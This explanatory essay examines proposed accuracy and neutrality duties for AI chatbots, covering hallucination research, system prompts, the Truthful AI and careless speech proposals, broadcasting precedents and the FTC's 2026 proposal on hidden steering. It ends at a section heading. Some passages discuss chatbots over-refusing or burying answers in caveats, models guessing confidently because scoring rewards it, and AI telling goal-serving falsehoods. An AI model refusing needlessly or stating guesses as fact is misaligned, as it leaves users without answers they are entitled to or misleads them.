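# Accuracy and neutrality obligations for AI chatbots used as information sources

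## How chatbots answer factual questions, and what a duty could cover

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text that builds an answer by repeatedly adding a likely next word or part of a word. People now ask chatbots questions they once took to a search engine, an encyclopedia or a newspaper, such as how much medicine a child can take, what a political party stands for or who holds an office. No editor reads the answer before it reaches the user, but the company behind the chatbot has made many decisions that affect what the answer contains. Governments are now asking what that company owes the user.

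The two main demands in the debate are that chatbots' answers be accurate, meaning that their factual claims agree with the best available evidence, and neutral, meaning that they favour no side of a contested political or moral question. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, asked for comment on a proposed policy statement under which companies that distort a chatbot's output for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), urged the agency to withdraw it. Much of their disagreement with the FTC depends on how a chatbot produces its answers, and the simple question "Who is the president of the United States?" is enough to illustrate that process.

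### Learning from text

In the first stage, called pre-training, a developer gathers a very large body of text and adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three kinds of material: what is public on the internet, what the company gets from partners, and what users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. According to OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI*, the company excludes sources that it knows have paywalls, consist mainly of personal information, break its policies or have opted out. Such rules can unintentionally change the balance of reporting and opinion that the model learns from, for example if paid newspapers drop out and free partisan sites stay in.

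A model can complete any sentence, even one about something its training text did not cover. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

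Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, show that such errors would arise even if the training text contained no errors at all. Their argument turns writing into sorting. Mix valid statements half and half with random plausible errors, and use the model to sort the pile: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The rate at which the model writes errors then has a floor:

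error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match its training text, which tends to be small after pre-training. A birthday has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is small too. Because birthdays follow no pattern, a model can sort the true date from the false ones only if the date appeared in its training text. The sorting error is therefore high, so the writing error must be high as well. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

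The name of the president, by contrast, appears constantly in training text. But that text stops at some date, the model's knowledge cutoff, and an office can change hands around or after then. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes such an error in Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic released in February 2026. The model would deny that Donald Trump was president because of its cutoff and the accurate information it had learned about his false claim to have won the 2020 election.

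A rule against any false statement would push companies towards abstention, the practice of declining to answer instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but avoiding errors this way makes it less useful. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts a stronger result from Xu and colleagues, that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Xu and colleagues' definition seems to count even "I don't know" as a mismatch where a right answer exists, so the two findings are compatible.

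### Ratings and written rules

After pre-training alone, a model is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions, so the developer adds a second stage called post-training. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

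Raters' scores reflect their tastes as well as their judgement. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that they often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. Ratings can introduce slant in the same way. David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, whom the three advocacy groups quote, observe that even a representative panel of raters would probably pass on the prevailing norms of its own society and period.

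Benchmark scoring also rewards guessing. Most of the benchmarks on which developers compete give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If wrong answers lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks rescored. They doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can outweigh all the others.

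Companies also train chatbots to follow written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, so a user can still ask for fiction. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reports that one section calls for fair representation of significant viewpoints from reliable sources. Someone still has to decide which viewpoints are significant and which sources are reliable. OpenAI also concedes that its released models do not fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can teach them things nobody intended.

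Post-training does not simply distort a model that was truthful to begin with. The three groups argue that there is no "unaltered" model that a regulator could order a company to restore, because pre-training fits a model to patterns in language rather than to facts. The technical record supports them. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This does not mean that all post-training choices are equally good.

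### Standing instructions and web search

A system prompt is text that a chatbot's company gives the model before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that it supplies current information, such as the date, and encourages certain behaviour. Anthropic added a line to Claude Opus 4.6's system prompt stating that Trump was president and giving the date of the inauguration. It dropped the line from the prompt for the next version, whose training text ran to January 2026.

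A sentence or two in a system prompt can thus change an answer for every user of a product, with no retraining. The 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains detailed instructions of this kind. If asked about current officeholders, the model is told to give its latest information, add that it may be outdated and point to web search. If asked about over-the-counter medicine for a child, it is told to find the product's label. If it can't, it is told to give no figure from memory and to refer the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or a doctor. If asked about politicians and parties, it is told to show the same willingness, effort and tone for every side, with differences only where the facts differ.

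A company could use the same tool to favour a political party or protect a sponsor. Design choices that push answers towards an aim the user did not set are known as steering, and the system prompt is the easiest place to make them. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT, but outsiders have trouble checking such promises. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to publish the system prompts of its consumer chatbots, and even that published text is incomplete. Willison quotes Claude's description of its own instructions, in which the guidelines on web search and citation are in separate, unpublished blocks. Other businesses that build on a model can write their own prompts, so the same model may answer differently in two products, and a duty would have to specify which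 company bears it.

With web search, the system sends a query, copies passages from the pages it finds into the model's working text, and writes an answer with links. This is the best remedy for outdated answers to questions about who is president, because a current page is more reliable than older training data. It also requires new decisions about when to search, which sites to rank first, and what to do when sources conflict. If a page is out of date, the answer can be wrong even though it cites a source.

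Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, isolated this step. They gave three models official statements of party positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections, then altered the evidence. With clear statements, the models averaged 97% in the German test on a combined score for faithfulness, impartiality and fitting confidence. Adding irrelevant passages barely changed the score, but removing the key passage lowered it to 86%, and adding a contradictory one lowered it to 80%. The models also toned down the parties' language throughout, which readers would not notice without seeing the original. The researchers used other language models to grade the answers and an automated pipeline that included a language model to prepare the evidence, so the figures are better evidence of where the weakness lies than of how often a live chatbot goes wrong.

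### Accuracy, honesty, neutrality and balance

An answer is accurate if it matches the facts, and honest if it states only what the system's information supports, with no more confidence than that information justifies. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Kalai's birthday correctly on the fourth try, the answer would have been accurate but dishonest, because the model would still have presented a guess as fact. A model that names last spring's minister and warns that the information may be old is honest even if the minister has since resigned. Peters and colleagues created a similar case by replacing a party's position in the passage a model was given with that of its ideological opposite. A model that reported the passage faithfully was honest but wrong about the party.

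Honesty in this sense is a meaningful demand because models have usable signals of their own uncertainty. Larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*. Whether these signals reach the user depends on the incentives in post-training.

Neutrality is also easy to confuse with balance, which means giving two sides equal space and weight and is only one way of being neutral. Suppose someone asks whether their country should build more nuclear power stations, and the chatbot replies that the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, that new plants often run years late, and that the waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. Each statement is true, but the answer is slanted because it omits the low emissions and steady output that supporters point to. The same person then asks whether nuclear plants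 emit as much carbon dioxide as coal plants for the same electricity. If the chatbot replies, "Experts are divided, with good arguments on both sides," it commits the error of false balance. The answer treats both sides equally but is false, because nuclear emissions are a small fraction of coal's.

Requiring chatbots to present both sides would improve the first reply but could produce the second. Anthropic tries to avoid this with a prompt that tells the model to state settled facts plainly and give no verdict on what is "genuinely contested". But deciding which questions are settled takes judgement, and people often disagree about exactly that.

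### What a duty could require, and where it could come from

A company can come under an obligation in four ways. A legislature can pass a statute, such as the California law on training data that OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* responds to. Courts can develop liability case by case, as people who relied on wrong answers sue and judges decide whether the company owed them a duty of care. A government can set conditions on what it buys, as President Trump did for federal agencies in the July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". And a company can make a public promise, which gains legal force if a regulator treats breaking it as deception.

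What the obligation demands is a separate matter. Take the parent who asks about a dose:

| Content of the duty | What it would mean for the child's dose |
|---|---|
| A result | The company answers for any wrong figure, whatever precautions it took |
| Reasonable care | The company answers if a sensible developer would have prevented the error, for instance by barring doses from memory |
| A process | The company must carry out set steps, such as testing medical answers before release |
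| Disclosure | The company must publish facts about the system, such as its instructions on medicines, and may answer as it likes |

A statute, a government purchasing rule or a company's own promise can each impose any type of obligation. The California statute requires disclosure, while European Union law, as Peters and colleagues read it, requires a process, the assessment of AI systems that influence elections. The federal purchasing order sets a standard for the product but lets vendors meet a requirement by disclosing their system prompt. OpenAI's promise about system messages covers the company's intentions and does not guarantee a result.

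The FTC argues in its proposal that because companies have presented chatbots as accurate and objective, secretly steering them towards other goals misleads buyers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that errors stemming from the limits of the technology, such as hallucinations, generally do not raise the same concern. The stages described above make this distinction harder to draw than it looks. A developer that rewards confident guessing has no political aim, but it has made a design choice that produces more false answers, and a rule aimed only at hidden agendas would not cover that choice.

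There are four positions on these options. Supporters of a legal duty of accuracy say companies that offer chatbots as sources of information should be legally liable for careless falsehoods. Supporters of neutrality say companies should not slant answers for political ends, especially without telling users. Opponents of government standards say officials must not decide which answers are accurate or balanced enough, because that power over speech is more dangerous than the errors it would correct. Supporters of disclosure say the law should require companies to publish the choices behind their chatbots' answers, from training sources to system prompts, but should not regulate the answers themselves.

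## The case for a legal duty of accuracy

Laws against false statements often require proof that the speaker meant to deceive, that the statement did damage, or both. Both are hard to show for a chatbot, which has no clear intentions and whose individual errors may do only slight harm. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) draw mainly on European law to propose a new legal duty for companies that provide language models.

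### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues call the problem careless speech. An answer is careless speech if it responds to a factual request, an average user would reasonably take it as true, and it has at least one of several faults. It may contain a false or invented statement, leave out context the reader needs, rely on one school of thought where several exist, or give no sign that a point is uncertain. It may also cite no sources, cite sources that do not support it, or summarise its sources wrongly. A request counts as factual even if only part of the answer depends on facts, so asking for the best way to cook a steak is a factual request.

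In December 2023, they asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson, a former British prime minister, had been indicted, though he never had been. Bing invented a scandal and linked to a *Financial Times* article about the separate troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump. But they worry most about subtler errors that only an expert would notice.

Careless speech differs from lying because nobody intends to deceive. It also differs from what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, where the speaker wants only to convince and is indifferent to the truth. Wachter and colleagues think Frankfurt's term fits a raw model but not a finished chatbot, because companies train chatbots partly to give true answers. But companies also have other aims, such as helpfulness and winning customers, and do not give truth priority. The carelessness is in their design decisions, so a company can be at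 fault even though no one has lied.

The definition of careless speech is very broad. Almost any short answer leaves out context that somebody would want, and Wachter and colleagues accept that observers can reasonably disagree about whether a particular answer is careless. A definition this broad is tolerable in a law that requires companies to reduce careless speech overall, but it would be a poor basis for fining a company over a single answer.

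### How the harm accumulates

Wachter and colleagues argue for a new legal duty because of a slow, collective harm, which grows as people repeat chatbots' errors, publish them and feed them into the training of later models. They compare it to environmental damage, where it is hard for any one victim to point to a particular loss. They set aside the harms that may follow when a careless answer misinforms someone, such as a financial loss or a damaged reputation, because they think existing law already deals with these.

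Part of this harm is that people's knowledge narrows. Language models are more likely to repeat statements that appear often in their training text, so majority accounts of history and science spread further than minority ones. The effect may strengthen each time a new model is trained on text that older models generated.

Errors can spread by the same route. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of the Scots-language Wikipedia by looking up individual words in a dictionary and keeping English sentence structure. The entries had few readers, so the mistakes survived. Developers train models on Wikipedia, and when Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it wrote as though Scots were English with an accent. They also describe how models sometimes invent the same non-existent software package repeatedly, which lets an attacker publish malicious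 code under that name and wait for programmers to install it.

The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence that it seriously harms public knowledge. A human introduced the original Scots errors, and the experiments Wachter and colleagues cite to show that models get worse when trained on machine-made data mostly involved images. They expected the same to happen with text, and conceded that nobody could yet give a full account of the collective harm. A legislature that acted on their argument would be relying largely on a prediction.

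### The gap in existing law

European law already requires advertisers to describe goods accurately, journalists to provide reliable information, and scientists not to fabricate results. Many countries also require archives to keep accurate records. Wachter and colleagues searched these rules for a duty that could apply to a general chatbot, but found that each covers only a particular profession, sector or public body. An advertiser who publishes a chatbot's error is still responsible for it, but the company that provides the chatbot has no matching duty.

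Human rights law does little to impose a duty of accuracy on chatbot providers. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights mainly bind public bodies, and their guarantees of free expression also protect incorrect statements. The European Court of Human Rights has generally declined to settle questions of historical truth, with exceptions such as Holocaust denial.

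The Charter leaves room for new legislation. EU judges have let lawmakers restrict businesses in the public interest, such as by banning wine sellers from calling their product "easily digestible". Wachter and colleagues argue that accurate chatbots could be a public interest too, though they admit careless speech does not fit easily among the interests judges have recognised so far.

They also examined technology and liability law as it stood, or as lawmakers had drafted it, in 2024:

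- Under the EU's AI Act, companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and providers of the most powerful models must test them for serious risks. Nothing in the Act requires the answers to be true.
- The Digital Services Act governs platforms that host other people's content, whereas a chatbot writes its own.
- The draft product liability rules covered losses such as injury and damaged property. Careless speech rarely causes these directly.
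- The draft AI liability rules required claimants to prove fault and trace their damage to a particular output, which is nearly impossible for someone who has merely absorbed a wrong idea.

The nearest precedent they found was a 2013 German ruling against Google over defamatory autocomplete suggestions, but it requires a company to act only after someone complains. The US FTC's proposal targets hidden ideological distortion, so it would not create a general duty of accuracy either.

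### What the duty would demand

Wachter and colleagues want a legal duty to minimise careless speech that would cover both general chatbots and single-purpose products built on language models. Providers would have to align their models with a diverse range of reliable sources and report to public institutions and civil society on how they do so. According to the University of Oxford's announcement of the research, *Large Language Models pose a risk to society and need tighter regulation*, the duty would place truthfulness above persuasiveness, helpfulness and profit. Companies would disclose their training data and their models' limitations, explain their post-training and prompt constraints, and build fact checking and confidence scores into the answers.

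For the parent who asks about a child's dose, this duty would mean the company could not rely on whatever figure appears most often online. The company would have to favour medical sources, have the chatbot show how confident it is, and explain how it trained the model. It is much less clear whether the company would be liable if it did all this and the figure was still wrong.

In its commentary on the proposal, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin similarly finds it unclear what the duty would require of developers. Wachter and colleagues criticize the AI Act for requiring testing and evaluation without imposing a duty to tell the truth, but most of their own demands are also procedural. Gilbert + Tobin concludes that they really want to change developers' incentives so that design and testing prioritize truth.

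Some of this vagueness is deliberate. Wachter and colleagues do not want any body, public or private, to be the sole arbiter of truth. They borrow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that people establish truth through fair debate, free of coercion and deception, in which anyone can question a claim. The "open, democratic processes" they call for would let members of the public help decide how companies post-train their models and which topics chatbots avoid, rather than vote on each fact. They also want local groups consulted on especially contentious subjects.

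Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell praise an OpenAI programme that funded experiments in public input, but insist that companies must not oversee such processes alone. Mittelstadt warns in the University of Oxford announcement that a few large firms could otherwise decide which sources are reliable and "ultimately what is true".

Wachter and colleagues criticize language models for turning truth into a matter of frequency and majority opinion, but a citizens' panel could do the same. They ask for diverse views but don't say what a provider should do if participants reject good evidence.

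### An earlier proposal: negligent falsehoods

The idea of a special standard for AI is older than ChatGPT. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote *Truthful AI* (2021) when the language model GPT-3 made too many mistakes for most people to trust it. They were more worried about later models, which might say whatever best served a goal, such as closing a sale, and tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people.

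Evans and colleagues proposed that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The test concerns what a system states, whatever it may "believe". They preferred this to a test of honesty because it is hard to establish what a system believes, and because a system rewarded for both honesty and a convenient falsehood might come to believe the falsehood.

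Evaluators would first estimate how likely a statement is to be true, using all the evidence, including any that emerged later. They would then ask whether an AI system could have known better at the time. To answer this, they could compare the statement with what other systems would have said in the same situation, because a test based on the particular system's abilities would let a company escape blame by releasing a weak system.

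Suppose an AI sales assistant claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all comparable systems would have given a much more accurate answer or said "I don't know". If no comparable systems exist, evaluators could build one.

Evans and colleagues want sanctions to rise sharply with the severity of a falsehood. They also want to prevent a pile of half-truths from outweighing a clear falsehood in a system's overall rating. One option is to give each claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1, then calculate how false it is as follows:

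falsity = (1 − accuracy)^a

A higher value of *a* gives more weight to severe errors. If *a* is 1, two claims with a score of 0.5 count as much as one that is completely false, but if *a* is 3, it takes eight.

Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on disputed statements afterwards. Certification works only if the company releases the same system that the certifier tested, but a new system prompt can change a chatbot's answers. Adjudication deals with real conversations, but requires records of them. Evaluators also need to understand a subject at least as well as the system does. In 2021, Evans and colleagues could assume that a group of human experts would beat AI on almost any question. That assumption is no longer safe, notably in mathematics, so evaluators would increasingly need help from AI.

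| | Evans and colleagues | Wachter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Certifiers before release, adjudicators after it, or both; they could be public, private or decentralised | No designated judge; companies report to public institutions and civil society, and the public helps shape the models |
| What counts as a breach | A statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, if AI systems of the day could have recognised this | A failure to minimise careless speech, including omissions, one-sided sourcing and missing signs of uncertainty |
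| Sanction | Options include penalties and loss of certification, rising sharply with severity | Possible liability, with no set penalty |

The 2021 standard is easier to apply to a single answer, but it would not cover the slanted reply about nuclear power, in which every statement was true. Evans and colleagues hope users could expose such slant by asking follow-up questions, such as whether a knowledgeable third party would find the conversation misleading. This helps only users who already suspect a slant. The duty to minimise careless speech would cover the slanted reply, but a regulator would need to decide which omissions matter.

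### Objections and replies

Language models predict text, and Gilbert + Tobin argues that they therefore cannot determine whether what they write is true. Wachter and colleagues largely agree, describing models as "incidental truth tellers". A duty to tell the truth need not demand the impossible, because it would fall on the company, which can choose better training text, get feedback from experts and test the model on hard questions. The negligence standard in *Truthful AI* also allows for the limits of current technology.

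The objection is therefore a good argument against making companies liable for every false answer, but a weak one against a duty of reasonable care. The findings of Kalai and colleagues support this distinction, since some errors are unavoidable but the industry could stop rewarding guesses.

Larger models contain usable signals of uncertainty, which also weakens the claim by Wachter and colleagues that such systems have no internal conception of confidence. But this helps the case for a duty, because a company is easier to call careless if it could pass these signals on to users and doesn't.

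Companies can also reply that users should check important answers themselves. By May 2024, ChatGPT carried a notice advising them to do so, and Gilbert + Tobin concludes that it is up to users to develop better habits. A user can check who is president in seconds by following a link to an official page, but subtle errors are harder to catch, since people often ask because they lack the expertise to spot a mistake. Google warned that even its own tool for checking Gemini's answers might match a statement to a web page that contradicts that statement.

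Evans and colleagues add that checking every answer is burdensome. People who respond by distrusting the chatbot altogether lose the benefit of its true answers. Checking also does little about collective harm, because a user who catches an error does not correct it for the next person who asks.

The number of users misled despite the warnings is a separate question. Wachter and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people found fast, confident speech more persuasive, but they say more research is needed on how this relates to belief in chatbots' answers.

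A duty could also make chatbots refuse too many questions, since a company can reduce its risk of penalties for false answers by answering fewer questions. Evans and colleagues would reduce this pressure by allowing almost any claim that comes with suitable caveats. A chatbot could say that minimum wages do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, provided it added that many people read the evidence differently. Evans and colleagues recognise that companies might then bury every answer in caveats, but expect users to prefer chatbots that don't. However, competition for those users may be too weak to prevent excessive caveats if every company fears the same penalty.

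Wachter and colleagues see some refusals as harmful in themselves. Chatbots that will not discuss a genocide, for example, may help to erase it from public memory. But a duty that places truthfulness above helpfulness could still encourage chatbots to refuse.

*Truthful AI* gives developers a better target in a footnote, which is to increase both the chance that a system's statements are true and the chance that it answers truthfully when asked. A legal duty could adopt this target by treating needless refusals as failures alongside false answers, though regulators would still have to decide how many errors to accept in exchange for fewer refusals. The right balance depends on the question. A chatbot does little harm if it won't give a child's medicine dose from memory and sends the parent to the label. But if the child has already swallowed too much, refusing to say whether to call for emergency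 help could do more harm than giving an imperfect answer.

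## The case for neutrality and against hidden steering

A chatbot can slant an answer about nuclear power without making a single false statement, so a duty of accuracy alone would not satisfy people who worry about political bias. Some of them favour a positive duty that would require companies to give balanced answers to contested questions, much as some countries have required of broadcasters. Others favour a negative duty that would let companies favour any view as long as they do not secretly steer answers. The US government has moved towards both by using its purchasing power to ask for neutral models and proposing to use consumer protection law against hidden steering.

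### Balance on the airwaves

From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, applied the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and give opposing views a reasonable chance to be heard. The FCC looked at a station's output as a whole, so stations did not have to balance every programme or give each side equal airtime.

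The Supreme Court upheld the fairness doctrine in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), after a Pennsylvania station aired a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and would not give Cook free time to reply. The Court's main reason was that more people wanted to broadcast than the available frequencies could carry. The government therefore had to choose who could use them, and it could require those it chose to give others airtime. The Court did not extend this reasoning to print. In 1974, it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers publish replies from election candidates they had criticised, even though Florida argued that a handful of owners controlled the press.

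By 1985 the FCC had concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged the coverage it was supposed to promote, because stations could avoid complaints by avoiding controversy. Cable television and new stations had also made the scarcity of broadcast outlets a weaker justification for the doctrine. The case that ended it concerned a station in Syracuse, New York, which had run advertisements for a nuclear power plant. A local peace group complained that the station had not aired the other side. The FCC first ruled against the station, then reversed itself in August 1987 and abandoned the doctrine.

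Two months earlier, President Reagan had vetoed a bill that would have written the doctrine into statute. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), from the technology policy think tank, quotes his veto message as a warning to the FTC. Reagan argued that the First Amendment exists to promote a diversity of views across public debate as a whole, not within any particular outlet.

Britain kept its equivalent. The Communications Act 2003 requires broadcasters to present news with due impartiality, and the regulator, Ofcom, interprets "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and the type of programme. Broadcasters need not give every view equal time or include every argument. In 2018 Ofcom found that BBC radio had broken the related rule on due accuracy by letting the former chancellor Nigel Lawson make claims about climate change without challenging him enough. A year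 later it fined the Russian state channel RT £200,000 for one-sided programmes on subjects including the war in Syria. The rules do not cover newspapers. People who defend the rules point less to the scarcity of broadcast frequencies than to broadcasting's power to influence people in their own homes.

### Would the same reasons justify a duty on chatbots?

The scarcity argument doesn't apply well to chatbots. No government issues a limited number of chatbot licences, and a dissatisfied user can switch to a competing product in a minute. Few companies can afford to build a leading model, but Florida lost when it made a similar argument about newspapers.

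The British argument from influence is more promising, provided chatbots affect what large numbers of people believe. Even then, balance would be much harder to enforce than in broadcasting, where everyone receives the same programme and a regulator can replay the recording. A chatbot's answers are private and vary with the wording of the question, and sometimes from one attempt to the next.

A station could also balance one programme with a later one, whereas a chatbot user may read only one answer. A regulator would therefore have to require balance within each answer, which encourages false balance, or sample thousands of answers and judge the overall pattern.

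The FCC's experience with broadcasters staying silent on controversial issues is the most worrying precedent. A station had a schedule to fill, which limited how much it could drop, but a chatbot company can refuse political questions for all its users at once. It would lose little if its paying customers mostly want help with code or correspondence.

If a legislature wanted a positive duty, Britain's "due impartiality" standard would be a better model than the Fairness Doctrine, which required a reasonable opportunity for opposing views, because the British standard lets a broadcaster treat a settled question as settled. But somebody still has to decide how much impartiality is due. British viewers accept Ofcom in that role partly because it has an independent board and a long record of published decisions, neither of which exists yet for chatbots.

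### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US federal government already asks for something close to a positive duty, but only in the language models it buys. Executive Order 14319, the July 2025 order on "woke AI", sets two principles for these models. Under the first, truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

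The order's main example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. The model is apparently Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced images of racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

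In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance (memo M-26-04) on how agencies should apply the principles. Agencies are to obtain basic documents from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and to give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can request more information where they need it, including details of training and bias tests. Under the guidance, agencies check neutrality mostly through documents, so vendors do not have to prove that each answer is neutral.

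A proposed contract clause published in June 2026, as quoted by Szóka and colleagues, would require the model to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and prohibit the contractor from intentionally embedding ideological judgements in the model's output.

A government agency may require even-handed summaries from the chatbots it buys, even though it could not impose that requirement on everyone. This becomes a problem if a company applies the same requirement to its public product, which it may do because one version can be cheaper to maintain than two. Szóka and colleagues also warn that if a company promises neutrality to win a federal contract, the FTC might later cite the promise as an advertising claim. They argue that the FTC could not presume the promise mattered to consumers, because the company made it under government compulsion.

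### How the FTC gets from advertising to deception

The FTC's proposal began as part of a campaign against state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a bill's ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws. In December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026).

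The FTC published its answer, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 1 July 2026, almost four months late, after a 2–0 vote. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, a month after comments closed, and it is not clear whether the agency has adopted a final version since. A final version would tell companies how the FTC reads Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, but it would not create new law.

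Under the FTC's 1983 test, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC's case that hidden steering meets this test begins with what companies promise. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists some of the marketing the agency cites, including Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC infers from slogans like these, and from people's use of chatbots to solve problems, a broader promise that each system aims for the best output its technology and resources allow.

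Szóka and colleagues dismiss the slogans as puffery, the legal term for boasts too vague to prove false. They point out that the *Encyclopedia Americana* of 1922 promised "scholarly impartiality" without political or religious prejudice, a more explicit claim than any the FTC quotes. They have a point about "truth-seeking", which nobody could measure. But companies also make narrower promises. OpenAI, for example, has committed not to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, and an investigator who found such a message would have evidence that OpenAI had broken that commitment.

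The FTC then argues that consumers have come to expect what companies promise, but its evidence is thin. The proposal says that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time, a figure taken from a *Forbes* column about Anthropic's research. In that research, Anthropic found that 8.7% of users checked facts and claims that mattered in their conversations with Claude. Szóka and colleagues object that the others may have been busy or uninterested rather than trusting. The figure would also miss anyone who closed the chat and looked the answer up elsewhere. A survey asking people whether they expect political neutrality from a chatbot would be better evidence, but the FTC does not cite one.

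If users expect a system's best answer, a company that has secretly trained it to serve another aim is likely to mislead them. The FTC's hypothetical example is a developer that trains a model to answer factual questions by correcting what the developer regards as "historical injustices" in the facts. The same reasoning applies whether the company is seeking profit, following a state law, giving in to public pressure or promoting its employees' politics. It does not cover hallucinations, but Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that a company could still get into trouble for misstating how often they happen. The FTC also exempts cybersecurity measures and limits on speech that the First Amendment does not protect.

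Moriarty, a former FTC adviser, notes that the agency is applying the ban on deception to companies' claims about their models, not to the models' output, a distinction that critics of the proposal often miss. A company may give its chatbot a strong political slant as long as it does not claim or imply otherwise.

The FTC treats too much as implied. On its reading, almost any company that sells a chatbot as useful has implicitly promised answers free of hidden ideology, even if its advertising never mentions politics. The FTC once resisted this kind of reasoning in its *International Harvester* decision, about tractors that could spray hot fuel. It refused to treat a seller's mere silence as deceptive because the concept of deception would then have almost no limits.

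### The disclosure exit

A company can avoid the charge by telling users what it has done. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reprints the FTC's explanation that the company would have to make clear it is pursuing aims other than those users asked for or would expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The further the system departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

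This works well in simple cases. If a political party releases a chatbot under its own name and says on every screen that the answers promote its programme, few users will mistake it for a neutral source. General chatbots are a harder case. Arnold & Porter asks whether a company could just say that its outputs comply with applicable law, including laws against discrimination, a question the FTC does not answer. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* concludes that boilerplate is unlikely to be enough, but that the proposal gives little guidance on what would be.

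The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, expects companies to put the same disclaimer on everything. It compares these disclaimers to California's cancer warnings, which appear on so many products that most people ignore them. If every chatbot carries a warning that it "may serve a hidden agenda," the warning doesn't help users tell which ones are slanted, or in which direction.

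Companies may also drop any design choice that officials could call ideological, rather than disclose it. No company would be keen to put the FTC's model notice above its chat window, since it says the system will "prioritize certain objectives over what users request and otherwise expect". If companies drop those choices, a rule that formally requires candour would work more like one requiring neutrality, which is one reason critics consider both the rule and the notice a threat to free speech.

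### Why state law is supposed to give way

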